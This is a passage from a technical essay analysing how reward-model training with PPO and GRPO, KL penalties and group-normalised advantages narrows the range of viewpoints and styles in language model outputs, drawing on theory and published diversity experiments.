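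Many comparisons in real datasets are less even than 55–45. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects, one on summaries and one on general instructions, in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. If every comparison in a dataset had the same split, 70% agreement would correspond to roughly 82–18. At $\beta=0.1$, the answer preferred by the 18% would appear less than once in a million samples. That is usually desirable if the 18% made mistakes, but on a subjective question they may have different preferences.

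### What one score leaves out

A 55–45 split may mean that every rater is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards the phased ban, or that the raters form two camps and 45% of them strongly object to the winning answer. The reward gap is 0.20 in both cases, but losing the full-ban answer would matter far more in the second. If the same camp is in the minority on many questions, its preferred answers can disappear from all of them.

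The harm comes from averaging people's scores before optimising, because optimisation then magnifies any lead one answer has in the average. If a developer instead trained a separate model for each camp and answered each user with a model drawn at random in proportion to the camps' sizes, about 45% of answers would recommend a full ban, however small $\beta$ was.

Rating scales have the same problem. An answer has the same mean score whether every rater gives it 4 out of 5 or half give it 5 and half give it 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on a dataset for training reward models, reports that some pairs of responses showed no overall preference even though their helpfulness scores differed by at least a point. It suggests that the likely cause is the averaging of annotators' conflicting preferences into one.

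A reward model can also mispredict people's average rating. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations, where creative writing was the most common type of request. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges, and with the probabilities 56 language models assigned to the answers. The automatic scores correlated less with human ratings among answers of similar quality, and also among answers on which raters disagreed most.

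Part of that fall would occur with any scoring system. When the human averages in a subset lie close together, random error accounts for more of the differences between them, and this lowers the correlation. Averages over 25 people are also less precise where those people disagree. Even so, a training program receives a definite number for each answer, including answers that people like equally well. If a reward model mistakenly puts two such answers 0.20 apart, the optimum at $\beta=0.04$ is again 99.3% to 0.7%, this time without any majority behind it. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's claims about how similar models' answers are, but they do not re-examine these ratings.)

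### A preference for typical text

Errors in a reward would do less damage to diversity if they were random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they lean in one direction, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the true quality of an answer:

$$R(y)=R_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

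Here the base model's probability for an answer stands in for how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

An unbiased reward preserves the reference model's odds between two equally good answers. Typicality bias gives the more common answer a higher reward, which increases its odds. If one answer is three times as likely as the other under the reference model, it becomes nine times as likely when $\alpha=\beta$, and about 47 times as likely when $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.04$. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, except that training builds it into the model.

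*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one large base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

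This is good evidence that raters of general assistant answers favour predictable text, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect on training. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so one cannot insert 0.57 directly into the exponent. Among equally correct answers, a clearly written one may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case part of the apparent bias is a preference for clarity. The test also does not cover whether raters favour conventional opinions on political or moral questions.

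It is also unclear whether post-training strengthens the bias in LLM judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training, using the model at every stage both to write short stories and to judge pairs of stories. The trained models wrote more predictably. Measured with a base model from the other family, their stories had 7–9% lower surprisal per token in one family and 24–25% lower in the other. But when the judges were asked which story was better, post-training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point.

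The study used only ten story prompts, and its data cannot rule out that the bias grew by up to about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. It measured change during training, so a judge could still have a bias from its base model. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which finished judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did. Their own judges instead became more sensitive to a story's length and the order of presentation after training. When asked which story was more *creative*, one judge chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time. These errors enter the exponent in the same way as any others.

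### How a lead grows without a KL penalty

Some developers, including those of Olmo 3, drop the KL penalty. A policy is then optimal if it produces only top-scoring answers, however it divides probability among them. That division depends on the course of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training favours whichever answer is already most probable.

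They replace the language model with a simple list of outcomes. Each outcome $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$ and a probability $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Raising the average reward by gradient ascent changes each score at the rate $p_i a_i$, so the odds between two outcomes change as follows:

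$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

An outcome's update scales with its probability because the model samples common outcomes more often, and each sample contributes to the update. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the probability of the more common one grows faster, and this growth makes its next updates larger.

For example, suppose that 50% of a model's answers recommend a phased ban, 30% oppose any ban and 20% are off topic. The judge gives a score of 1 to every answer that addresses the question and 0 to the rest. Solving the equations numerically shows that, by the time off-topic answers have fallen to 1%, about 78% of answers recommend a phased ban and about 21% oppose any ban. The ratio between these two equally scored views has risen from 1.7 to about 3.7. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept it at 1.7.

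Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a model with GRPO and a bonus for varied behaviour. It found both destinations early in training, but by the end nearly all of its samples went to the one with more paths. A viewpoint that a language model can express in many ways could have a similar advantage, although a grid is very different from a conversation about cars.

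Sinha and colleagues' equation does not support their claim that collapse is inevitable under any optimisation method. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, on average, the scores do not change. In the example with off-topic answers, the drift slows as those answers disappear, because the advantages of the remaining ones shrink towards zero. An update rule that changed each score by $a_i$ instead of $p_i a_i$ would not change the odds between equally rewarded answers. The model is also a list of independent outcomes, whereas in a real network, reinforcing one answer changes the probability of similar ones. It still follows from the argument that tied rewards do not guarantee lasting diversity.

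### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

With a KL penalty, any answer that the reference model can produce remains possible at the optimum, because the optimal policy multiplies its reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive. The usual reply to concerns about collapse is that the penalty rules it out. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that a model they train to write plausible mathematical errors avoids mode collapse because the penalty gives every action a non-zero probability.

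Users, however, see only samples. In the 55–45 case with $\beta=0.04$, the minority answer has a probability of about 0.7%, so someone who asked the question sixteen times would have only a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. With $\beta=0.001$, the value in the first stage of DeepSeek-R1, the same reward gap gives odds of about $10^{87}$ to one against it. The minority answer still has a nonzero probability, but nobody could draw enough samples to find it.

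A stronger penalty would help, but no single value of $\beta$ suits every question. Assuming Bradley–Terry rewards and equal starting probabilities, keeping the minority answer at 10% or more requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.09 for a 55–45 split and at least 0.39 for a 70–30 split. Rescaling the rewards would change these thresholds, but they would still differ between questions.

Updating the reference model during training weakens the penalty further, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(R/\beta)$ again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimum after $k$ rounds is the same as for a single round with $\beta/k$. Ten complete rounds at $\beta=1$ would turn a 55–45 split into 88–12. The equivalence assumes that each round reaches its optimum, which may not happen in practice.

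The direction of the penalty makes a difference too. Standard practice uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reverse KL divergence. The forward version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, grows sharply when the trained model neglects something that the reference model often writes. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum, in which $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

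$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

For the 55–45 case, this gives 91% to 9% at $\beta=0.04$, compared with 99.3% to 0.7% under the reverse divergence. At $\beta=0.001$, the minority answer still has only about one chance in 400, but the decline is no longer exponential. The distinction may matter in practice because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, GRPO may have estimated the forward divergence by accident.

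Raising $\beta$ has a drawback in either case. In simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, a stronger reverse penalty spread probability over more of the high-reward answers but also left more on the low-reward ones. For the car question, if the judge gives the same mark to a competent case against the ban and to the history of trams, the penalty keeps both in the proportion in which the reference model produced them.

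## What comparison within a group adds to the narrowing

PPO also concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, so any effect specific to GRPO must come from how it computes advantages. Subtracting the group's mean reward changes little. Vojnovic and Yun show that without dividing by the standard deviation, the reward part of the objective is the average reward, shifted by a constant and multiplied by $1-1/G$, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. Shen and colleagues identify the division as the step that separates GRPO from similar methods such as RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group without rescaling the result.

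### Small differences become full-strength signals

Suppose that five of eight answers to the car question recommend a phased ban and score 7.1 each, while the other three recommend a full ban and score 7.0. The mean is 7.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.048, which gives these advantages:

$$\frac{7.1-7.0625}{0.0484}\approx+0.77,\qquad \frac{7.0-7.0625}{0.0484}\approx-1.29$$

If the full-ban answers had scored 4.1, the gap would be three points instead of a tenth of a point, but the standard deviation would also be thirty times larger, so the advantages would be the same. A judge that scores compromise answers slightly higher than the others therefore has the same effect on the model as one that scores them much higher.

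When a group contains only two distinct scores, the size of the gap between them cancels out of the advantages. If a share $p$ of the answers has the higher score, the advantages are $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for those answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for the rest. With seven phased-ban answers and one full-ban answer, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. The penalty on each full-ban answer therefore grows as full-ban answers become rarer.

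A judge's slight preference has this much influence only when the marks differ little for other reasons. In the original car example, the marks ranged from 4 to 8 with a standard deviation of 1.22, so an extra tenth of a point would have added only about 0.08 to an advantage. Early in training, differences in competence may hide the judge's preference. Once training has removed most of the rambling and off-topic answers, the marks are closer together and the same preference accounts for more of the remaining difference.

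The division also magnifies random errors in the scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* drops it for this reason when training on scores from a reward model. Random errors partly cancel out because their direction varies from group to group, whereas a consistent preference in the scoring pushes the model in the same direction every time.

### Where GRPO converges

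Vojnovic and Yun work out the distribution at which GRPO would settle, meaning one that further training on its own samples would not change. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, one can write their result as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1-a(y)/\beta}$$

where $a(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get on average if the model wrote the other answers in its group. The denominator has to be positive, so every answer that remains must have an average advantage below $\beta$. With $\beta=0.04$, even the best answer can be only slightly better than its competitors on average. This is possible only if nearly all the competitors score as well as it does, so the worse answers must have become very rare.

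The standard objective leads to the Gibbs distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average of the reference model's distribution and one that favours high rewards. GRPO replaces the reward with an advantage that depends on the model's other answers, so $\pi$ appears on both sides of the equation for $\pi$. That equation also has a fraction in place of the Gibbs distribution's exponential.

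The fraction comes from the way GRPO estimates the KL penalty. For each sampled answer, the program computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

Averaged over the model's own samples, this equals the reverse KL divergence, as DeepSeekMath intended. But training follows the gradient, and when the program differentiates this expression with the samples held fixed, it gets the gradient of the forward divergence. (Vojnovic and Yun use the names "direct" and "reverse" for what the previous section calls reverse and forward.)

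With groups of two, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher. Scores of 7.1 and 7.0 have a mean of 7.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and any other pair of unequal scores gives the same result. On average, an answer's advantage is the probability that it scores higher than the other answer minus the probability that it scores lower. This is essentially the reward in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise preferences instead of scores.

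In large groups, the result is simplest for a question with only two possible answers, A and B. If A has the higher reward, its advantage is $\sqrt{(1-\pi(A))/\pi(A)}$, as in the formula for two scores. Putting this into the equation for $\pi$ gives

$$\beta\big(\pi(A)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\big)=\sqrt{\pi(A)\,\big(1-\pi(A)\big)}$$

The rewards determine which answer is A, but their size doesn't affect A's final probability. That probability depends only on $\beta$ and the reference model's starting probability for A, and when $\beta$ is small, the starting probability hardly matters. Vojnovic and Yun prove that A ends with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, or 99.8% when $\beta=0.04$, however rarely the reference model wrote it.

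The table compares the objectives on the rater disagreements from the previous section. Each entry is the final share of A, assuming that a reward model has learned the split exactly and gives each answer a fixed score, that the reference model writes A and B equally often, and that $\beta=0.04$.

| Objective | 51% prefer A | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward with reverse KL | 73% | 99.3% | 99.996% |
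| GRPO without standard deviation, large groups | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| GRPO, large groups | 99.96% | 99.96% | 99.96% |

Under full GRPO, a majority of 51% has the same effect as one of 60%. At 60–40, the standard objective leaves B with even less probability than GRPO does, so GRPO does not always concentrate probability more. The two objectives differ most when the split is close, and on a subjective question that is often when both answers are worth keeping.

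Fixed scores contribute to this result. If 55% of raters prefer A, a reward model turns their preferences into a fixed ranking in which A wins every time. If the program instead used one randomly chosen rater to compare each pair, then with groups of two, A would win by an average margin of only 0.10, and its final share would be 84% instead of 98%.

An answer's advantage in a group of $G$ answers cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in magnitude. This limit is 1 for two answers, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for sixty-four, so larger groups can penalise a rare, slightly lower-scoring answer more heavily.

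The division also weakens the KL penalty as the model narrows. In large groups, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ leads to the same final distribution as leaving the rewards unchanged and multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. If the rewards for A and B differ by 0.1 and the two are equally common, $\sigma$ is 0.05 and a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.002. When the split is 99% to 1%, $\sigma$ is about 0.01 and the same $\beta$ acts like 0.0004.

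These results rest on several assumptions. Vojnovic and Yun describe where training would stop but do not show that it gets there. They ignore clipping, which is reasonable if each step is small, and assume that the reference model gives some probability to every answer considered. They also optimise the distribution for each question separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all questions. The large-group formula also requires exactly two answers and a judge whose marks do not fluctuate. If there is a third, much worse kind of answer, or random error in the marks, the standard deviation no longer shrinks in proportion to the gap between A and B, so the size of the gap matters again. The analysis includes no training runs, and the percentages are better read as a guide to the direction of the effect than as forecasts.

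### Rare answers and the luck of the draw

A program can reinforce only the answers that the model writes. If the model argues against any car ban 2% of the time, a group of eight answers will contain no such argument in 85% of cases, a group of sixteen in 72% and a group of sixty-four in 27%. When the view is missing, raising the probability of other answers tends to lower its share.

A rare answer with a high score gets a large advantage when it does appear, so missing samples do not by themselves put rare answers at a systematic disadvantage. The problem is that chance differences build up. In the equation of Sinha and colleagues, the more common of two equally rewarded answers grows faster on average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same drift for GRPO and adds the effect of finite groups. Even if two good answers start out equally likely,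 one will usually appear more often in a given group, and the update then gives it a lead that later groups tend to widen.

Lochab and colleagues tested this with a simple model that chooses among 20 outputs, three of them correct. Correct outputs earned a reward of 1 and the others 0. They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty, using five random seeds for each of three starting points. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one became dominant in all five runs. The final entropy among correct outputs was about 16% of its maximum, so the effective number of correct outputs fell from 2.6 to about 1.2. With a milder ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the same thing happened in every run, and the effective number fell from almost 3 to about 1.4.

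The runs with equal starting probabilities are the most informative because the average drift between the correct outputs is then zero and the reward favors none of them, so only random sampling can separate them. One output still came to dominate in every run. The first output did so in three runs and each of the others in one.

In Lochab and colleagues' own model, an answer whose probability has fallen far below one divided by the group size could still be sampled occasionally and reinforced, so they go too far in calling the loss irreversible. But actual training gives few such chances. In their mathematics experiments, training went through the prompts twice and sampled eight answers each time, for a total of only sixteen answers per prompt. A solution with a steady 2% probability would never appear for 72% of prompts.

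The small number of visits to each prompt also limits the feedback loop, because no prompt gets hundreds of consecutive updates, as one does in the simple model. A language model would drift this way only if updates on some prompts affected its answers to others. For example, if the model happened to recommend a compromise more often on several policy questions, reinforcing those answers could make it favour compromise on others.

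Some indirect evidence comes from real models. Lochab and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters using a version of GRPO that shifts credit towards the less probable correct answers in each group. This version averaged 0.215, compared with 0.182 for ordinary GRPO, on a measure of how many of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. The result fits their explanation, but giving rare answers more credit could increase diversity whatever caused the narrowing.

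All of these experiments used verifiable rewards. The argument also applies directly when a judge gives whole-number scores and responses tie exactly. Exact ties are rare under a reward model, but two framings can still tie on average if the scores within each framing vary more than the averages differ.

When a rare framing scores higher on average, training can still favor a more common one at first. Suppose 60% of answers recommend a phased ban and score 7, 10% oppose any ban and score 8, and 30% are poor answers that score 4. The mean is 6.2, so before any division the advantages are 0.8 for the phased ban and 1.8 for no ban. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's frequency gives 0.48 and 0.18, so the phased ban at first gains on the better answer. Once the poor answers are gone, the mean lies between 7 and 8 and the phased ban has a negative advantage, so the better answer can catch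 up as long as the model still writes it. If two answers have tied scores, the one that falls behind has no higher reward to help it recover.

If the judge prefers the framing that is already common, drift and the judge's preference both make that framing more common. Typicality bias would have this effect. The experiments by Lochab and colleagues do not measure how strong the combined effect would be.

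### No credit for being different

GRPO compares the answers' scores but not their content. Suppose seven answers recommend a phased ban and one makes a competent case against any ban. If all eight score 7, every advantage is zero, and the eighth answer gets no credit for being the only one to oppose a ban. If the judge gives it 6.9 instead, its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in eight attempts at an arithmetic problem.

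Duplicate answers each receive full credit. In that second case, the seven phased-ban answers have an advantage of 0.38 each, even if they are nearly word for word the same. Their advantages sum to 2.65, which equals the size of the penalty on the one answer that differs. A human editor choosing eight proposals would probably value the seventh near-copy less than the first, but the ordinary GRPO reward does not discount repeats. Changing this requires a reward that depends on the content of the other answers, as in methods that score the group as a set.

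### Removing the standard deviation or the KL penalty

Dropping the division makes the advantages reflect the size of the judge's preference again. In the example with marks of 7.1 and 7.0, the advantages become +0.04 and −0.06, compared with +1.13 and −1.88 for a gap of three points. If the developer keeps the KL penalty, a small lead is then less able to overcome it, and the final share of A for a 51–49 split in the table above falls from 99.96% to 71%.

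Without a KL penalty, dropping the division instead changes the balance between prompts. For a single prompt with a large group, dividing every advantage by the same number changes the size of the step but not its direction. Without the division, a question on which the judge has a slight preference no longer counts as much as one with large differences in quality. The model should narrow more slowly on questions where the preference is slight, but nothing in the objective stops it from eventually settling on the judge's favourite. Olmo 3 was trained this way, with neither the division nor the penalty.

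Developers have not made these changes mainly to preserve viewpoints. Shen and colleagues describe DAPO, a GRPO variant for long reasoning tasks. It drops the KL penalty because the model is expected to move far from its starting point, and a fixed reference would restrict exploration. That argument is reasonable for mathematics, where an automatic check can reject bad answers however far the model moves. It is weaker for contested questions, because the reference model may contain viewpoints that the judge undervalues.

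Correcting the KL penalty while keeping the division could reduce diversity further. Vojnovic and Yun show how to change the estimator so that its gradient matches that of the reverse KL divergence. With this change, the odds against the lower-scoring of two answers would be about $7\times10^{10}$ to one, compared with about fifty to one under GRPO's usual penalty, assuming the answers start out equally common, scores are fixed, groups have two responses and $\beta=0.04$. Their equations imply that in large groups the lower-scoring answer would disappear completely for any $\beta$ below about 1.5. The apparent mistake in the original penalty therefore protects minority answers to some extent. This too is a theoretical result about the final distribution.

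### What PPO shares, and how far GRPO drifts

PPO also trains on samples from the current model and scores answers one at a time, so common answers still tend to gain probability faster, rare ones may go unsampled, and answers get no credit for being different. But PPO does not divide by the spread of scores for each prompt, so a gap of 0.1 on the car question stays small beside a gap of three points elsewhere. Standardising advantages over a whole batch of prompts would also keep the first gap small relative to the second.

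Both methods also use clipping, which can hold back rare wording. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 50% can rise to 60% in one round before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shen and colleagues report that this can make a model settle too early on its most probable tokens. DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain more probability in each round, and PPO could do the same.

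Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared methods directly in *Beyond Importance Sampling*. They trained a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from a dataset of helpful conversations and scored its answers with an existing reward model. Each method ran for 400 iterations with three random seeds and four answers per prompt. The table gives averages over the last 100 iterations, with the standard deviation after each figure. RGPO, the method they propose, reduces the influence of answers that have become much more probable than they were under the reference model.

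| Method | Reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

GRPO drifted about 1.8 times as far from the reference model as PPO, with a gain in reward that is small compared with the variation. Its drift kept growing during training, while PPO's stayed roughly stable. RGPO reached about the same reward as GRPO with less than half the drift, which means much of GRPO's drift was unnecessary for that reward.

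PPO had a KL penalty and GRPO did not, so these results cannot show that comparison within a group caused GRPO's extra drift. Testing that would require running both methods with the same penalty, or both without one. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of narrowing. A model can move far from its reference by adopting a new tone or format while keeping its range of opinions, or stay fairly close while losing a view that appeared in only 2% of the reference model's responses.

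## Experiments that train with GRPO on judged tasks and measure diversity

The clearest measurement of narrowing under GRPO on open-ended prompts comes from the baseline in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The paper proposes Darling, which rewards answers for differing from one another, and compares it with ordinary GRPO. The ordinary GRPO runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, both already post-trained, and used 10,000 random prompts from WildChat. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored them. The runs used the standard GRPO objective, with division by the standard deviation and a KL penalty.

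The researchers measured diversity with NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers, normally out of ten, and with the share of distinct 4-grams, which measures variety in wording. To measure quality, they had GPT-4o judge responses to AlpacaEval's general instructions and Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge responses to EQ-Bench's creative-writing prompts.

| Model | Distinct answers | Different 4-grams | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative win rate | EQ-Bench score |
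|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 |
| Llama 8B after GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 |
| Llama 70B before | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 |
| Llama 70B after GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 |

The smaller model lost 61% of its distinct answers. Ten responses to the same question would now contain about two different answers instead of five. Wording hardly changed. The share of different 4-grams fell by about one percentage point in the smaller model and rose by three in the larger one. As with the Olmo 3 stories, a measure of wording alone would not have shown the loss.

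The 70B model's count fell by 22%, but it started closer to the minimum possible count of 1. Counting only answers above that minimum, the 8B model lost 75% and the 70B model lost 33%. Before this training, the 70B model already recommended Amazon in all four printed samples when a user asked where to shop first for a leather wallet, so GRPO could not have narrowed that set further.

Some of the lost answers were probably poor. NoveltyBench counts poor answers too, and the researchers did not repeat the count without them. But the 8B model trained with Darling kept 5.49 distinct answers and scored higher than the GRPO model on every quality benchmark, so improving quality did not require losing diversity. Darling's count may be somewhat inflated because its reward used the same kind of classifier as the benchmark. This does not affect the plain GRPO model's drop from 5.28 to 2.08, since that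 model never trained on the classifier.

The size of the quality gain depends on the benchmark. For the 8B model, the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative prompts rose by 54 percentage points, while the EQ-Bench creative writing score rose by 23 points, less than 4%. The two benchmarks use different prompts as well as different judges, so the gap cannot be attributed to the judges alone. Still, the 8B model lost most of its variety and improved very little on EQ-Bench.

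### Role-play, with PPO as a comparison

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to answer in character. Their 11,895 training examples combined material about particular characters with commonsense questions to be answered in character. They ran PPO and GRPO with numerical rewards, keeping the decoding settings, optimiser and training budget the same. This is one of the few experiments that compare the two methods on a judged task and measure diversity.

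To measure diversity, they embedded the answers and counted the clusters. They also report distinct-2 and the average distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour. The last column of the table gives the judge's score for matching the character's style.

| Model | Training | Clusters | Nearest-neighbour distance | Distinct-2 | Style mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 3.28 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 4.04 |
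| | PPO | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 4.71 |
| | GRPO | 1.98 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 4.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 4.08 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 3.21 |
| | PPO | 1.97 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 4.77 |
| | GRPO | 2.39 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 3.53 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 3.38 |
| | PPO | 1.60 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 4.83 |
| | GRPO | 1.39 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 4.80 |

Training reduced the number of clusters in every model, by 52–55% with PPO and 40–61% with GRPO. In the two larger models, GRPO preserved more diversity than PPO on all three measures. It preserved less in the 0.6B model. In theory, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation should make small preferences more damaging to diversity, but any such effect was too weak here to make GRPO consistently less diverse than PPO. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, so differences of 0.2 to 0.4 clusters between the two methods may be due to chance.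 The drop from the untrained models is much larger and appears in all six runs.

Some narrowing is desirable in role-play, since a model playing a gruff sea captain should not sound polite in one answer out of four. The untrained models' low style marks suggest that some of their clusters were out of character. But GRPO did more than remove bad answers, because it also lowered a separate mark for following instructions and answering sensibly, from 3.11 to 2.51 on the 3B model and from 3.00 to 2.44 on the 1.5B model. On the 0.6B model, this mark rose from 1.79 to 2.99, but distinct-2 fell to a third of its original value, so the wording also became much more repetitive, possibly within each answer as well as between answers.

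In one further run, Cao and colleagues tested whether the form of the score matters. They trained the 3B model with a judge that compared pairs of answers instead of giving numerical scores, with no reward for variety. They discarded pairs for which the judge's preference changed when the answers were swapped. The model ended with 1.84 clusters, slightly fewer than the 1.98 under ordinary GRPO. Comparing pairs avoids arbitrary scores but still reinforces whatever the judge tends to prefer.

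*Debate as Reward* (2026) also compares PPO with GRPO under a judged reward, using a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. The average novelty score was 3.77 before training, 4.14 after GRPO and 3.56 after PPO. Each idea was scored separately, so a model that proposed the same unusual idea every time would score very well. A higher novelty score is therefore not evidence of greater diversity across answers.

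### Creative writing

Evidence on plain GRPO in creative writing is limited, despite the number of papers. Hou and colleagues trained a rubric-based baseline on 17,444 writing prompts, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The open model gpt-oss-120b judged whether each answer met each rubric criterion. They then used 32 creative prompts to compare this baseline with the original Qwen3-4B and a model trained with their own method, RISE-RL.

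Their measure concerns style and framing more directly than a count of distinct answers does. A language model judge compared two anonymous sets of six responses and rated, from −3 to 3, which was more varied in sentence style, organisation, narrative perspective, tone and imagery. The researchers instructed it to ignore similarities that the prompt required and not to give credit for new names or places. They repeated each comparison with the sets and responses in three different orders. Two stories with the same plot could count as different here if one is a bitter monologue and the other a calm description, whereas on NoveltyBench a change of tone alone generally does not count.

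The main result is that RISE-RL increased diversity by 5.8% over the untrained model, but this does not measure the effect of plain rubric training. The gain is also small, at less than a fifth of a point on the judge's scale if the untrained model scored near the midpoint of 0.5. Because the scores come from comparisons among three models, they rank the models but don't show how varied each model's responses are.

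The rubric-trained baseline's quality scores suggest a limit to what it learned. On the 14-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 63.2 to 76.9 on WritingBench, which uses detailed criteria much like those in training, but stayed at 64.9 on a creative-writing benchmark. Hou and colleagues mention diversity collapse and a failure to find high-scoring answers as possible reasons why ordinary training does badly on such prompts, but they did not test which was responsible.

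In their short-story experiments, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos call one model variant "GRPO-only" because it skipped an earlier stage of training on fiction. Its reward still included credit for variety in genre, tone, style and names. With 3,000 prompts, ten stories per group and a KL weight of 0.001, mean embedding distance rose from 0.125 to 0.167. This run shows that GRPO can widen a model's range when variety is rewarded, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a quality reward.

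Their measurements also show that the models' stories varied little even before training. Human stories written for the same prompts were 0.297 apart on the same scale. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at about 42% of that distance, and Gemma-2-9B at nearly the same share. The human stories came from a community of writers, so this compares one model with many people, but that is still relevant to anyone who uses a single model in place of a group of writers.

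Rajendhran and colleagues trained a plain GRPO model to write stories, as a control for their own recipe. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 1,400 prompts, with six stories per group and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. When GPT-5.4 judged story quality, the model's average score rose from 18.5 to 49.7, compared with 68.7 for human stories. Their main results cover quality and length but do not compare multiple stories from the same prompt.

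During development, the researchers noticed that models trained on the rubric's positive criteria consistently produced purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. Even with the penalty, human readers found some of the final model's stories heavy and full of jargon, though these readers saw the version whose training groups each included a human-written story, not the plain GRPO version. If a reward for vivid scenes and a distinctive voice leads a model to write in the same ornate style every time, its stories become more alike even if their plots differ. Counting plots or genres would not detect this, and the researchers did not measure how common the effect was.

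### A parallel from image generation

Image models trained on human-preference scores show a similar pattern. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1-dev, with a version of GRPO adapted to images. The generator produced a group of images for each caption, and a preference model scored each image separately. The images became more alike as training went on. For the caption "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", the trained baseline produced nearly identical facial expressions and camera angles.

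The table gives the baseline's results at the end of training. Perceptual distance estimates how different two images generated from the same caption look to people. The distance from the original model is FID, a standard measure that compares collections of images. A higher FID means a larger change.

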